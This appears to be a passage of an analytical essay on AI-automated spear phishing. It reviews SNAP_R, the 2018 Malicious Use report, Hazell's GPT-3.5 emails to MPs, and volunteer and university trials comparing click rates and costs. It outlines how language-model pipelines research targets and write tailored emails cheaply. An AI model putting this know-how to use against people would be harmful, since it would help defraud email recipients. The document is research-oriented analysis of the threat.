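SNAP_R entered the AI policy debate through *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI. It covered only technology that researchers had already demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years.

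Brundage and colleagues based their argument about phishing on the trade-off between effort and success that Seymour and Tully had charted. They expected AI to ease this trade-off because an AI system can do some tasks more cheaply than a person, and an attacker can do more of them by adding computing power. If software took over the research and writing, more people could carry out spear phishing, including people who did not speak the victim's language. Attackers could also work faster and target victims who had not been worth the effort before.

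"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" listed SNAP_R first among its "impressive and troubling proofs of concept". It reported "a high rate of clicks" but gave no number and no comparison with a human. This was a fair use of the evidence, because SNAP_R had shown that a program could run a whole campaign. SNAP_R had not shown that its tweets worked as well as messages a person had researched and written, so the claim that AI would ease the trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of attacks was still a forecast.

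Brundage and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, there was "no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks". The only known cases were experiments by security researchers such as Seymour and Tully. They added that evidence would be hard to recognise, since a successful phishing email does not show whether a person or a program wrote it. They did point to demand for such a tool, citing Russian hackers who had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. Doing this by hand would probably have taken a lot of work.

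### Hazell's assessment

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) thought that progress since 2018 had helped bear out this forecast, but gave SNAP_R little credit. Hazell wrote that the program took significant expertise to develop, could write only basic tweets, and worked six times faster than a human with a similar click rate, and called these results "modest and likely unscalable". The similar click rate is consistent with the later count of the journalist's messages. Hazell did not explain why the results were unlikely to scale, but Twitter's rate limits and its restriction of Bossetta's account support the point.

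Anderljung and Hazell (2023) used SNAP_R in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* as evidence that even fairly simple AI systems can make attackers more efficient. They dated it to 2018, the year of the academic paper. They proposed that companies offer advanced language models only through online services, where the owner can record suspicious requests and investigate the users behind them. SNAP_R fits that proposal poorly, because its makers trained their own network on a rented machine for about $86.

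Like SNAP_R's LSTM, large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word, but they are far larger and learn from far more text. Hazell wrote that they became a practical tool for criminals at the end of 2022, six years after Murray's forecast, when the public gained access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. To test this, Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of British Members of Parliament, had GPT-3.5 condense them into biographies, and generated individual emails to more than 600 members for a fraction of a cent each. Hazell did not send the emails, so the experiment measured the cost of writing them but not how many people would click.

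Hazell also set out why the cost matters. In simplified form, an attacker gains by writing to someone if

p × v > c

where p is the chance that the message works, v is what a success is worth, and c is the cost of preparing the message. When a person has to research each target, c is high, and only wealthy or powerful people are worth the trouble. If c falls to a few cents, ordinary people become worthwhile targets even when p is small. SNAP_R's makers had kept its target selection aimed at executives, but a cheap enough program has less need to choose.

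### A trial with 101 volunteers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured clicks by 101 volunteers. They recruited the volunteers through flyers and email lists around universities, offering a five-dollar gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field, and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers waited until the study was over to tell them that the emails imitated phishing and that their clicks had been counted. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan.

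The researchers divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25:

- The control group received a piece of ordinary spam that mentioned a research seminar. The researchers had toned it down until email programs accepted it. Of this group, 12% clicked.
- A second group received an email by human experts offering work as research assistants, and 54% clicked.
- For a third group, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an individual email, and 54% clicked.
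- The fourth group received emails produced in the same way, except that a person could correct them first. The rate was 56%.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the automated emails performed on par with human experts. But the groups were so small that a rate of 54% means 13 or 14 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Only the difference from the control group is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

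The human experts also had an easier and less personal task than "spear phishing" suggests. They sent a single email to their whole group, relying on the interest that students and researchers often have in research jobs. The trial therefore compared messages that a machine tailored to each recipient with a well-chosen message that people wrote for a group. Researching each recipient brought no visible gain in clicks for this audience, although about 40% of those who gave feedback on the AI-written emails said the personal details had made them trust the message. The study's researchers did not expect the shared email to work on a larger and more varied group.

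They also reported rapid progress, since models in 2023 had needed human help to match experts. In an earlier trial by Heiding and colleagues with 112 participants, emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44%, and those written by people up to 79%. Between the two trials, the best rate for AI-written emails rose by ten percentage points, while the human rate fell by 25. The gap closed mostly because the human emails did worse, which may reflect different participants or a weaker email.

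The saving in labour was clearer. Doing the program's work by hand for four people took the researchers 34 minutes per person, mostly for research. The program did it for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

### A trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) presented a much larger test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, at the USENIX Security conference that August. They ran it with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information about 4,010 of them.

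For 3,310 of the employees, a program searched the web for each person's address and read the first five results. One language model picked out the relevant text, a second wrote a profile, and a third chose a fictitious sender and composed the email. Most of these emails were about academic matters such as conferences or collaborations. All the models ran on the researchers' own hardware and were small compared with commercial ones. For another 100 people, a senior researcher did the same work by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

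The generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, the machine-tailored ones from 10.0%, and the researcher's from 24.2%. Seymour and Tully had tried to chart the same three quantities in 2016 with numbers from unrelated studies. Czybik and colleagues measured them at one institution, over the same two weeks, by the same standard.

The comparison with generic phishing still overstates what tailoring added. Everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic ones did not. The researchers anticipated this and also sent generic emails to 600 people who did. Click rates in those groups averaged about 6%, so among comparable people tailoring less than doubled the rate, rather than almost tripling it. Some of that increase may come from the emails' subject matter, because an invitation to collaborate could appeal to more people than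 a password notice.

Over 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked on the program's messages, but only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles did. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept less closely to the facts that made a message personal. People with the longest profiles may also have been more careful, although they were only slightly less likely to click on generic emails. Either way, the result casts doubt on SNAP_R's preference for users with prominent profiles.

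### Why the results differ

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers | 7,741 employees |
| What they expected | Marketing emails | A phishing exercise |
| Generic email | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by a person | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per recipient) |
| Cost per automated email | about 4 cents | about 3 cents |

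The automated emails did 5.4 times as well with the volunteers as with the employees. Much of this difference is unrelated to who or what wrote the emails, since the generic emails also did about three times as well with the volunteers. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, while the employees had previously taken part in phishing training and, a week before the test began, were warned and told to delete anything suspicious.

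A factor of about 1.8 remains. Heiding and colleagues used stronger commercial models, and they knew each volunteer's field and affiliation from the sign-up form, which helped the program find the right person. Czybik and colleagues got better profiles from ChatGPT than from their small models when they tried it on a few consenting people, and they regard 10.0% as a lower bound for what an attacker could achieve.

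The two trials set different tasks, which may explain why their results also seem to conflict on whether machines have caught up with people. In Braunschweig, the researcher wrote to each person individually, using the same kind of information as the program, and got more than twice its click-through rate. The researcher had only 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be as low as 17%, but that is still well above the program's 10.0%. The trial shows that a skilled person beat small models, but not how the strongest models would have done.

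The program's advantage was its low cost. At seven minutes an email and a click-through rate of 24.2%, the researcher needed about 29 minutes of work for each click, which comes to nearly $10 at $20 an hour. The program's clicks cost about 30 cents each. Its click-through rate was less than half the researcher's but clearly higher than that of generic phishing, and it was cheap enough for an attacker to write to everybody. These results are good evidence for the forecast by Brundage and colleagues, and much better evidence than SNAP_R could provide.

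The program also faced fewer obstacles on email than SNAP_R had on Twitter. The researchers had arranged for the university's spam filter to let their messages through, but when they checked what would have happened otherwise, the filter and a second security system flagged one of 3,949 emails. As in 2016, the links led to a harmless page, so neither trial measured how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

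### Social media posts as material

Both trials drew mainly on web searches. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used people's own posts, as SNAP_R had. They collected 3,268 public Instagram posts by 200 users and had five language models write nearly 18,000 emails based on them. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, because later ones added little new information. A typical email used only one or two facts about its target, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented the rest. SNAP_R had used even less information, but a language model can build a coherent story around a single fact.

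The researchers considered it unethical to send the emails, so they showed a selection to 70 paid participants, who rated how suspicious each one looked from 1 to 5. The AI-written emails scored 2.75 on average and real phishing emails 4.44. Ordinary business emails scored about 3, so the participants found the AI-written phishing no more suspicious than genuine mail. However, the emails were not addressed to the participants, who therefore could not notice a wrong detail about themselves or wonder how a stranger knew about their holiday. The study shows that the emails looked plausible, but it produced no click-through rate to compare with SNAP_R's.

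### Evidence from real attacks

By 2023, some researchers thought that the attacks forecast in 2018 had begun. Hazell cited the security company Darktrace, which had reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers between January and February 2023 and linked it to the spread of ChatGPT and similar programs. The timing is consistent with that link, but a one-month rise does not show who or what wrote the messages, and Darktrace, like ZeroFOX, sells protection against such attacks. Anderljung and Hazell pointed to discussions on criminal forums as clear signs that attackers were using language models for spear phishing. Forum posts are better evidence of interest and use than of success, because they do not show how many people were deceived.

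Figures on harm do not separate AI-written messages from others. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the count includes every kind of phishing. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. If that is right, making messages easier to tailor could do serious damage, but the estimate does not show how much of the tailoring was automated.

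Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues looked more directly at what attackers send. They had language models classify 6,000 emails reported since September 2023 to a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. The models labelled 3,937 as spear phishing but rated only 8.6% of these as personalised, compared with at least 75% of the emails generated from Instagram posts. The models evidently applied the label loosely, since spear phishing is personalised by definition. Still, the low figure suggests that most attackers in the sample were not doing what SNAP_R had demonstrated in 2016, even though the means had become cheap. Truvé's 2017 explanation, that the old methods still worked, may still apply. The database may also miss the best attacks, because it contains only emails that somebody recognised as phishing and reported.
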